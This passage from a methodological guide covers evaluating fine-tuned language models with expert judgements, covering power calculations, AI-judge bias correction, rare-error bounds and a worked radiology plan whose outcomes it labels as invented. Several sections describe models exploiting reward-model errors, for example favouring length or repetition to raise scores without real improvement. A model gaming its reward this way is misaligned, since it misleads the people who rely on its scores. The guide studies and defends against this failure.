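The correlation fell for all four properties. For HIV, the predictors classified 70% of the benchmark molecules the same way, as active or inactive, but only 52% of the generated ones. When Lawrence and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the random forest's predictions, the generator could exploit that predictor's errors unless they also required the new molecules to stay similar to the originals.

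Selection may explain part of the fall in correlation. The researchers ranked candidate molecules partly by the random forest's predictions. If the generated molecules in the comparison had been selected using that ranking, their scores would vary less, which lowers a correlation even when the predictors are equally accurate. The predictors were also trained on laboratory measurements, not expert preferences.

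An expert project can run the same check with almost no extra resources. It trains two reward models on the same labels, preferably starting from different pretrained models, and uses both to score outputs from the base model and from each saved version of the generator. These outputs should be a random sample, not only the best ones, to avoid the selection problem. If the correlation between the two sets of scores falls from 0.8 to 0.4, that would be a good reason to go back to an earlier version or ask the experts to look at the new outputs. A stable correlation is much less informative, because if both reward models give higher scores to long reports, their scores will stay correlated as the reports get longer.

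## Testing the tuned model with fresh expert judgements

After tuning, the developers need fresh expert judgements to find out whether experts prefer the new outputs. A higher reward model score doesn't show that they do, because tuning raises the score by design. The training labels mostly describe the base model's outputs, and held-out labels measure only how well the reward model predicts choices between old outputs.

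In drug discovery, for example, scores can fail on new outputs. Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark to Bench*, replayed nine past projects from three companies with MAGI, an AI agent that proposes molecules and scores them with predictive models. The proposals were predicted to meet the goal in six projects, but nobody made the molecules and measured them. Success depended on how accurate the predictive models were on the proposed molecules rather than on how the agent generated them. In one project, the proposals fell short of the target solubility, which lay outside the range of the predictive model's training data.

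### A blind comparison with the base model

The developers first collect prompts not used in training, drawn from the places where people will use the model. Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*, measured how closely the wording of a model's impressions matched that of radiologists' impressions, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. On ultrasound reports, the model scored 51 at the hospital that supplied its training data and 25 at a second hospital. A test at the first hospital alone would have missed this drop, though part of it may come from a different writing style.

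For each prompt, an expert picks the better of two outputs, one from the base model and one from the tuned model, with blinding and random order and sides as in the pilot. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, strongly preferred whichever answer came second. Experts may have a milder position bias, and randomising the sides stops it from favouring either model.

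Comparing the tuned model with the base model also protects the result if the experts' standard shifts, as it may have in the pathologist study.

At least one judge, and ideally every judge, should have supplied no training labels. If some judges did supply labels, the developers should report the model's win rate separately for each group. Small differences between the groups won't be informative. With 100 comparisons from each group, win rates of 66% and 55% differ by 11 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points.

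Finally, the developers fix the number of judgements in advance. If they plan 100 comparisons but check the result after every 20 and stop as soon as it looks significant, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. They should also decide beforehand how to count ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each model keeps the expected win rate at 50% when neither model is better.

It helps to include every version worth testing in the same session. *EuroExec* (2026), a study in which experts judged AI answers to executive decision tasks, warns that another batch of evaluators would produce different numbers. It adds that an organisation gradually loses access to its experts, which makes it hard to extend an old test to a new model.

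### How many comparisons to collect

The number depends on the size of the improvement that the developers want to detect. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when the true win rate is 50%, and ask for an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real improvement. If the true win rate is w, the number of independent comparisons they need is about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))]² / (w − 0.5)²

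The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 782 |

Halving the improvement over a 50% win rate roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. A small project can therefore confirm a large gain but is unlikely to confirm a win rate of 55%. A simpler formula in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives almost the same numbers, with 50 comparisons for a win rate of 70%, 197 for 60% and 785 for 55%.

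Suppose the tuned model wins 60 of 100 comparisons. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a proportion, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed win rate and z is 1.96. With p = 0.6 and n = 100, it runs from about 50% to 69%. The tuned model could be much better than the base model or barely better at all. This uncertainty is no surprise, since a test with 100 comparisons has only about an even chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%.

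In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compares methods for small samples in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for a single proportion based on 15 to 100 results. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), can give impossible values. For 19 wins out of 20, it gives 85% to 105%, while the Wilson interval is 76% to 99%. Arawjo also advises against using bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, for samples under 100, because they were too narrow in nearly every setting.

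### When 200 judgements count as fewer

The sample sizes above assume independent judgements. If four radiologists judge the same 50 prompts, they produce 200 judgements, but an unusually easy prompt affects four of them at once. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) describes the standard way to express this loss, as an effective sample size:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

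Here n is the total number of judgements, m the number in each group and ρ the correlation between two judgements in the same group. If the models win about equally often, ρ for two experts judging the same prompt is their kappa. With a kappa of 0.4, the 200 judgements carry as much information as 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.4), or about 91, independent ones. Giving each radiologist a different set of 50 prompts would avoid this loss.

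Giving each radiologist different prompts would not remove the uncertainty that comes from having only four radiologists. Suppose the tuned model's true win rate varies between radiologists, with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Choosing four of them at random adds a standard error of 10 / √4, or 5 points, however many prompts each one judges. With 50 different prompts each, the total margin of error is about 12 points, compared with 7 for 200 independent judgements, so the 200 judgements are as informative as about 66 independent ones. This matters if the developers want to make a claim about radiologists in general, but not if the tool is only for those four.

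In Serapio and colleagues' test, five chest radiologists rated impressions for 60 CT reports, a number the researchers chose based on the time and resources available. If every radiologist rated every report, that makes 300 ratings. If two radiologists' ratings of the same report had a correlation of 0.4, those 300 ratings would give about as much information as 115 independent ones.

Experts also rated the model's impressions for 40 reports and the original radiologists' impressions for the other 20, so the two groups contained different patients. The only two lung-transplant cases and the only aneurysm were in the group of 20. The model's clinical accuracy averaged 3.56 out of 4, compared with 3.75 for the originals, but the difference in cases could explain some of this gap. Comparing two impressions of the same report avoids this problem.

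### Four chemists and 12 pairs of molecules

Llompart and colleagues ran a small blind test of MAGI with four chemists. In 12 of the 28 questions, a chemist saw a molecule the agent had proposed and a similar real compound from the same project, and had to say which came from the AI. Neither the chemists' individual accuracy nor their combined accuracy was distinguishable from chance.

A chemist who guesses will get six out of 12 right on average, and a score must be at least 10 to stand out from chance. Someone who can recognise the AI's molecule 70% of the time will score at least 10 only about a quarter of the time. The test could therefore easily have missed a useful ability in any single chemist.

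If all four chemists answered every question, there were 48 answers. If half were correct, the 95% interval would run from 36% to 64%. The interval should be wider than that because the chemists all judged the same 12 pairs.

The result makes it very unlikely that the AI's molecules had a flaw that the chemists could easily spot. If the chemists could have recognised them 90% of the time, they would have averaged 43 correct answers out of 48. But the test can't rule out that they recognise such molecules 60% of the time. It also doesn't show that the molecules are good, because a chemist may be unable to tell two poor molecules apart.

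Another 11 questions came closer to measuring quality. In these, the chemists chose which of several candidates to test next, given a stated goal. The candidates came from two methods of generating molecules and from the real compounds, and the chemists didn't favour any source. With at most 44 choices, even an exact three-way split would be compatible with a true share of 48% for one source.

To show that two models are about equally good, the developers have to define "about equal" before the test. For example, they could require the whole 95% interval for the win rate to lie between 40% and 60%. If the true win rate is 50%, they need about 260 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of meeting that requirement.

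### Correcting an AI judge's win rate

Suppose an AI judge prefers the tuned model in 68% of 1,000 pairs. The developers then give another 100 random pairs to both the AI judge and an expert, with these results:

| | Expert prefers tuned | Expert prefers base | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge prefers tuned | 53 | 15 | 68 |
| AI judge prefers base | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The correction adds the average difference between the expert and the AI judge on the shared pairs to the AI judge's win rate on the 1,000:

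68 + (58 − 68) = 58%

The AI judge and the expert disagree on 20 pairs, and 15 of those disagreements favour the tuned model. The error can be large enough to invent an improvement. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relationship

AI win rate = w × q₁ + (1 − w) × (1 − q₀)

where w is the true win rate, q₁ is how often the AI judge agrees when people prefer the tuned model, and q₀ is how often it agrees when they prefer the base model. In the example, q₁ is 53/58, or 0.91, and q₀ is 27/42, or 0.64. If tuning had achieved nothing, so that w was 50%, the same judge would still report a win rate of about 64%. With 1,000 pairs, this would look like a clear success.

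To see how much the AI labels add, the developers compare variances. With the 100 expert labels alone, the variance of the win rate is

0.58 × 0.42 / 100 = 0.00244

The corrected estimate has one source of error from the 1,000 AI labels and another from the differences on the 100 shared pairs. Those differences are +1, −1 or 0. Their average square is 0.20 and their average is −0.10, so their variance is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The total is

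0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000 + 0.19 / 100 = 0.00212

Dividing 0.00244 by 0.00212 gives 1.15, so each expert label is worth about 1.15 labels without the AI judge.

A better weighting increases the gain. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight for the AI labels as

covariance / [(1 + n/N) × variance of the AI labels]

where n is the number of shared pairs and N the number judged only by the AI. The covariance is 0.53 − 0.58 × 0.68 = 0.136, so the weight is 0.136 / (1.1 × 0.218), or about 0.57. The variance falls to 0.00167, and each expert label is worth 1.46 labels, or about 1.5.

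| Method | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI labels, uncorrected | 68% | 65% to 71% |
| 100 expert labels | 58% | 48% to 68% |
| Both, full weight | 58% | 49% to 67% |
| Both, best weight | 58% | 50% to 66% |

These intervals use the standard formula, which is adequate for samples this large with win rates near 50%. The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it excludes the corrected estimate. Even with the best method, it is unclear whether the tuned model is better.

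As in training, the expert's pairs have to be a random sample. Choosing the weight from the same 100 labels makes the interval slightly too narrow, which matters more with fewer labels. Arawjo's method moves the estimated weight towards a more stable value and reports no result with fewer than 15 human labels. In simulations covering a wide range of biases, statistical tests with this correction had a false positive rate close to 5%, while tests on raw AI scores often did not.

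The correction is still needed when people and the AI judge agree closely. For ratings on a scale, Arawjo found the highest risk of a false positive when weighted kappa was between 0.8 and 0.9, a range researchers usually call almost perfect agreement. This is probably because a judge with little random error can make even a small bias look statistically significant. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it.

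*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the AI judge's error rates into the estimate. These rates can vary between kinds of output, which would help if, for example, a judge were reliable on normal scans but not on rare tumours.

### How many expert labels an AI judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on these savings. If ρ is the correlation between the expert's verdicts and the AI judge's, then no unbiased method that treats the two sets of verdicts as its only information can multiply the value of an expert label by more than

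1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, ρ² is about 0.35, so the limit is 1.53, even with unlimited AI labels. The 1,000 labels already provide most of the possible benefit.

In their best-known result, Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² can't exceed one half when the AI judge's agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score. Such a judge can save at most half the expert labels. Suppose experts would accept 95% of a model's reports, and the judge agrees with them on 95% of the verdicts. At best, the judge flags all five bad reports in every 100 and wrongly flags five good ones. Only half the flagged reports are bad, so the experts still have to check them. Here ρ² is 0.47, so an expert label used with the judge is worth at most 1.9 labels used without it.

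This result doesn't cover the win-rate example, because the AI judge's 80% agreement is higher than the tuned model's 58% score. A comparison with the base model will rarely meet the condition unless the tuned model wins nearly every time. The result matters more when experts accept or reject single outputs from a model that is already good.

In practice, the savings in expert labels were often smaller than the theory allows. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers, using GPT-4 as a judge never doubled the value of expert labels, though it came close for some models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged a much weaker one.

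An AI judge that gives a probability instead of a verdict provides more information, which consistently increased the savings on MMLU. The condition also may not apply if the judge is specialised or if checking is much easier than writing. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it tests, the limit rises from two to four. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes giving experts more of the items on which AI ratings are hard to trust. The developers then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

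Other work from 2026 turns the same mathematics into planning rules. Chen and colleagues estimate that an AI judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of about ρ². With a ρ² of 0.35 and a very large number of AI labels, the 194 expert comparisons needed to detect a win rate of 60% would fall to about 127. Arawjo considers an AI judge worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2.

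The developers should measure ρ on pairs like those in the test. Chen and colleagues point out that predictions of a difference can be much better or worse than predictions of the two separate values. An AI judge might reliably tell a hospital's good reports from its bad ones but fail to pick the better of two drafts about the same patient.

### Rare serious errors

A tuned model can have a higher win rate even if it makes more dangerous errors. If tuning raises the share of reports with an invented tumour from 0.5% to 2%, the extra errors will lower the win rate by about 1.5 points at most, and better wording in other reports could easily outweigh that. Experts should therefore record serious errors separately from their preferences.

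Finding no errors in a small sample is weak reassurance. If the true error rate is 3%, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 reports is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. An error-free sample of 100 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is at most about 3%. This upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of reports, so getting it below 1% takes 300 error-free reports and getting it below 0.1% takes 3,000. One error in 100 reports raises the limit to 4.7%.

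An AI judge can search many more reports, but the developers have to know how often it misses an error. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate at which a judge reports failures:

limit for the judge = false alarms + (detection rate − false alarms) × true limit

Suppose at most 5% of reports may contain serious errors, and the judge flags 80% of the reports that do and 10% of sound ones. If the serious error rate were exactly 5%, the judge would flag 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95, or 13.5% of all reports.

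The detection rate is hard to measure because a random sample contains few serious errors. Experts can insert errors into 50 sound reports and see how many the judge finds. If it finds 40, the 95% interval for the detection rate is 67% to 89%. Real errors may be harder to spot than inserted ones, so experts should also read some reports that the judge passed. Adding cases where mistakes are likely, such as rare tumours, will reveal more errors than a random sample, but the developers must not report the error rate on those cases as the overall rate.

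### Variety, general ability and repeated training

A model that gave every chemist the same excellent molecule could win every comparison and still be useless for finding new drugs. To check variety, the developers can generate several outputs per prompt from both models and measure how similar each model's outputs are to one another. Llompart and colleagues measured variety as one minus the average similarity between all pairs of molecules in a round. They found that REINVENT, an established molecule generator, produced more varied molecules than the language model. The chemists had no preference between the two methods, so their choices alone would not have revealed the difference. Broken outputs can also raise a variety score, so it makes sense to measure variety only among outputs that pass a basic quality check.

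To test general ability, the developers can give the model the same benchmark questions before and after tuning. They should count the answers that changed, because most unchanged answers give no information about the effect of tuning. Suppose the tuned model gets 40 questions wrong that the base model got right, and 20 right that the base model got wrong. On a test of 500 questions, this is a drop of four percentage points, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 100 tests. Experts also have to check the qualities they listed before tuning.

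A win rate from one training run applies only to the model from that run. Llompart and colleagues ran each condition of their study once and acknowledge this kind of limitation. To find out whether the procedure works reliably, the developers need to repeat it with different random seeds and, if possible, different samples of the training labels.

Testing every run with experts is expensive. If four runs share 200 comparisons, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the test can detect a collapse but not a modest difference. The developers can use benchmarks and an AI judge to look for unusual runs, and save most of the expert comparisons for the version they plan to release. They have to choose that version before the final test, because choosing the one that scores best would inflate its win rate. If five versions are all as good as the base model and each gets 100 comparisons,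 the highest of the five win rates will be about 56% on average, through luck alone.

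## A worked plan for 1,000 expert judgements

The hospital group in this example and all its results are invented, but the figures from named studies are real. The group uses a language model to draft the short summary at the end of each radiology report. It wants drafts that its radiologists prefer, and it can afford 1,000 expert judgements. Ten radiologists take part. Four supply the labels for building the reward model, and the other six judge only the final test.

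| Use | Judgements | Who gives them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (60 pairs, three experts each) | 180 | Four training radiologists | Rewrite the question if agreement is below 60% |
| Blind repeats | 40 | The same four | Choose a remedy if agreement is low |
| Training comparisons | 480 | The same four | Use the reward model only if it gets at least 39 of the 60 agreement pairs right |
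| Final test | 300 | Six test radiologists | Keep the new method only if the whole 95% interval for its win rate is above 50% |

Each training radiologist gives 175 judgements and each test radiologist gives 50. The developers write down the decisions before collecting any labels, so nobody can adjust a rule to suit a result.

### Agreement comes first

The developers collect the agreement labels first because the training labels would be little use if the radiologists hardly agreed. Three judgements per pair also produce a majority label, so the same 60 pairs can later test the reward model. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study in which linguists rated computer-generated speech, treats three raters as the practical minimum for a stable estimate of agreement. In *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists rated about 100 pairs of chest X-ray reports, so 60 pairs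 is a fairly small set.

In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians compared pairs of answers to medical questions, and all three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs. At that rate, the three radiologists here would all agree on 33 of the 60 pairs and split two to one on the other 27, so any two of them would agree 70% of the time on average. With 60 pairs, the margin of error on that 70% is about eight points.

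If agreement is below 60% (a kappa of 0.2), the developers rewrite the question before buying more labels. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), annotators labelled research questions by outcome, such as answered or not addressed, and reached a kappa of only 0.17. The paper concluded that the next version needed fewer categories, criteria annotators could check, and a measured level of human agreement before anyone scored an AI judge.

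In the radiology study by Phadke and colleagues, half of the raters' written comments concerned the level of detail. The hospital might therefore improve its question by setting a word limit in the model's instructions and asking radiologists to compare drafts of similar length. Checking the new question on another 60 pairs would use 180 of the judgements set aside for training, leaving 300.

The blind repeats help the developers decide what to change. If radiologists repeat their own choices but disagree with colleagues, the hospital has to decide whose preference to follow. If they often reverse their own choices, the question may be unclear or the drafts too similar. With only forty repeats, self-agreement of 80% has a margin of error of 12 points, so the repeats can reveal only a large difference.

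In the example, the radiologists agree with one another 70% of the time and with themselves 80% of the time, so the project continues.

### Testing the reward model on 60 pairs

The 480 training comparisons each cover a different report and come from one radiologist. After training on them, the reward model scores the majority's preferred draft higher in 45 of the 60 agreement pairs (75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%).

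With 70% agreement between radiologists, about five of the 60 majority labels are probably wrong, so even a perfect reward model would match only about 55 of them. Another radiologist with the same preferences would match the majority about 76% of the time. The reward model therefore seems about as good as one radiologist, but the interval is wide enough that it could be much better or worse.

The pass mark is 39 because a model that guessed would reach it only 1.4% of the time. A mediocre reward model with a true accuracy of 65% would still fail about 45% of the time. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which studies how to validate AI judges against people, recommends at least 100 items and finds three annotations per item sufficient. Following that advice would require another 120 judgements.

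The developers can get a second estimate without new labels by cross-validating on the 480 training comparisons, as the Novartis chemists' team did. Its margin of error is about four points. The training comparisons have single labels, which contain more errors than the majority labels on the 60 pairs, so a reward model that scores 75% on the 60 pairs should score about 69% in cross-validation.

The test drafts also have to come from the model the hospital plans to use. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can be misleading when the test outputs differ substantially from those the reward model will score in use.

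### If the reward model fails

If the reward model gets 38 or fewer right, the hospital stops at better prompting or written criteria. The 480 comparisons are still useful, because a language model can derive criteria from them. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 70 preference pairs. For each pair, a language model proposed criteria that might explain the choice. An AI judge applied them, and if the judge picked the wrong answer, the language model revised the criteria. The researchers then removed overlapping criteria and grouped the remaining 60 or so under five headings.

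With these criteria, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 74.4% to 80.9% on RewardBench 2, a test of how well judges recognise good answers. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. These were general benchmarks, and Xie and colleagues warn that criteria from ordinary conversations may miss the nuances of specialised fields. The hospital's criteria would come from its own radiologists' choices, which helps, but it should also check the resulting judge on the 60 agreement pairs.

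### Best-of-4 before fine-tuning

If the reward model passes, the hospital can generate four drafts per report and show the radiologist the highest-scoring one. If the radiologists dislike the results, the hospital can turn the selection off.

Theory also supports this choice, up to a point. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that with a well-chosen N, no other way of selecting from the base model's outputs can guarantee a substantially better win rate. In their result, the possible loss from the reward model's errors grows in proportion to

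N × ε × ln(1/ε)

where ε is the share of pairs the reward model ranks wrongly. With N = 4 and ε = 0.2, this comes to 1.3, more than the whole range of possible win rates. The theorem is therefore a reason to keep N small, but it guarantees nothing for a reward model this inaccurate.

The evidence against immediate fine-tuning comes from *Human or Synthetic?*, in which Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used different numbers of human comparisons to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. An AI judge then compared each model's summaries with reference summaries. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, averaged over two runs.

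| Human comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 76 | 33% |
| 230 | 20% |
| 769 | 28% |
| 3,000 | 31% |
| 6,000 | 42% |
| 12,000 | 53% |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set damages an ability the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Two other models, which could barely summarise at the start, did not get worse. The models were first trained to imitate the preferred summaries, then trained with DPO. The imitation stage may have caused much of the drop, because the human-labelled summaries could have been worse than the ones Qwen already wrote. DPO on the hospital's own drafts might avoid this, but the risk is a good reason to try best-of-4 first.

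If draft quality follows a bell curve and the reward model's errors are independent of quality, 75% accuracy on the agreement pairs implies that radiologists should prefer best-of-4 to the base model roughly 65% of the time. At the ends of the accuracy interval, the expected win rate is about 59% (for 63% accuracy) and 68% (for 84% accuracy).

### What the final 300 can detect

With 300 independent judgements and no ties, the hospital has an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of about 58%, which is just below the lowest win rate expected for best-of-4.

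The hospital should allow ties, because the radiologists may see no difference between some drafts. In *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025), one radiologist compared 100 pairs of X-ray reports, preferring the tuned model in 33 and the original in 7, with 60 ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 63%, with an interval of 57% to 69%. If the radiologist had tossed a coin for each tie, the expected win rate would be the same, but the interval would widen to about 53% to 72%.

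If the true win rate varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 10 points, using six test radiologists instead of three reduces the margin of error on the average win rate for radiologists in general from about 13 points to 10.

Testing best-of-4 uses the whole budget, so testing a fine-tuned model would require new judgements. A hospital that expects to fine-tune could reserve 100 of the 300 judgements for best-of-4 and 200 for the fine-tuned model, but it could reliably detect only win rates of at least 64% for best-of-4 and 60% for the fine-tuned model.

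### Which choices rest on judgement

The order of the steps is better supported than the exact numbers. Studies have found that agreement among experts can be low, that fine-tuning on small datasets can damage a model, and that reward scores can rise without outputs improving. Labelling each training pair once also has experimental support, although *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* presents its result as specific to its data.

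The 60% threshold for agreement, the 40 repeats, the choice of N = 4 and the split between training and testing are all matters of judgement. If the hospital moved 100 judgements from the final test to training, the highest possible gain would rise by 2%, according to the theory of Aouad and colleagues and assuming that one labelled output in ten can inform a new case. The smallest win rate the test could reliably detect would rise from 58% to 60%. Neither change is large, so a somewhat different split would also be reasonable.

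### With 300 or 5,000 judgements

| Use | 300 in total | 1,000 in total | 5,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, three experts per pair | 90 | 180 | 600 |
| Blind repeats | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Training, or deriving written criteria | 70 | 480 | 3,300 |
| Final test | 140 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Win rate detectable with 80% power | 62% | 58% | 54% |

With 300 judgements, the hospital shouldn't train a reward model. It uses 70 comparisons to derive written criteria, as Xie and colleagues did, and tests whether the criteria improve the drafts. Without repeated judgements, it has to discuss disagreements with the radiologists to find their causes. There is little evidence that 70 pairs are enough in medicine. *From Feedback to Checklists* (2025) developed checklists for clinical notes using user feedback from about 22,000 patient encounters, and had 506 pairs with expert preferences.

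With 5,000 judgements, the agreement set grows to 200 pairs, which narrows the interval around an accuracy of 75% to 69–80%. The developers can save about a third of the training labels for a second round on new outputs. They can also run two final tests, with 300 judgements for best-of-4 and 700 for a fine-tuned model. Best-of-4 should still come first, because Qwen's summaries in the Reddit experiment were worse than the untrained model's even after 3,000 comparisons.

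### First outcome: the radiologists prefer the new drafts

In the first invented outcome, the test radiologists prefer the best-of-4 draft in 150 cases and the base model's draft in 90, with 60 ties. The win rate is 60%, with an interval of 55% to 65%, so the hospital keeps best-of-4.

The radiologists also find serious errors in four of the 300 selected drafts and five of the base model's. This gives no sign of harm, but the true error rate for selected drafts could be as high as 3%, so radiologists still have to check every draft.

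Fine-tuning makes sense only if generating four drafts per report is too slow or expensive, which is unlikely for such short texts. If the hospital does fine-tune, it can track the share of drafts that stop mid-sentence. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' experiments with AI-made labels, this share rose from 5.5% to 17.5% as the win rate fell from 88% to 79%. A sharp rise is a reason to stop and test, but a steady share doesn't show that the model is safe.

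### Second outcome: the score rises but the radiologists see no gain

In the second outcome, the selected drafts score one standard deviation higher than the base model's on average. The radiologists prefer them in 118 cases and the base model's drafts in 122, with 60 ties. The win rate is 49%, with an interval of 44% to 54%, so the hospital turns the selection off and doesn't fine-tune.

Taking the highest of four scores would raise the average by about one standard deviation even if the scores were random. The test is also large enough to make a true win rate of 58% very unlikely. The developers therefore look for a fault in the reward model, first checking whether length affects its scores.

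The selected drafts average 62 words, compared with 45 for the base model's. In the 150 cases where the selected draft is at least 15 words longer, its win rate is 41%. In the other 150 cases, it is 58%. In the 60 agreement pairs, the radiologists preferred the longer draft in 38 and the shorter one in 22. The reward model was right on 34 of the 38 but only 11 of the 22. Always choosing the longer draft would have got 38 right, one short of the pass mark.

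The reward model had apparently learned to favour length. This often worked for ordinary pairs because the longer draft was more likely to include a useful measurement. But the longest of four drafts was often long because it repeated itself. Comparing the reward model with the length rule before the final test would have given an early warning.

Real radiology models have failed in similar ways. *CheXalign* (2024) tuned chest X-ray models using automatic scores and found signs that the models exploited report length, though the evidence was less clear for one model. According to *RadMatch* (2026), tuning with GREEN, a score based on errors found by a language model, produced reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on the RadGraph-F1 score instead led to very short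 reports and improved only that score.

The training and test radiologists may also want different things. To check, the hospital pays for 60 extra judgements, in which the training radiologists compare drafts from the final test. They prefer the selected draft 52% of the time, so they don't see a clear gain either. The margin of error is about 12 points, so the two groups could still differ moderately, but length remains the more likely cause.

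The easiest repair is to set a word limit and let the reward model choose only among drafts that meet it. The developers can also retrain the reward model on the existing comparisons, giving more weight to pairs of similar length. Either repair needs a new final test. If the hospital can't run one, it should keep the base model, because 60 agreement pairs are too few to show that the repair has worked.
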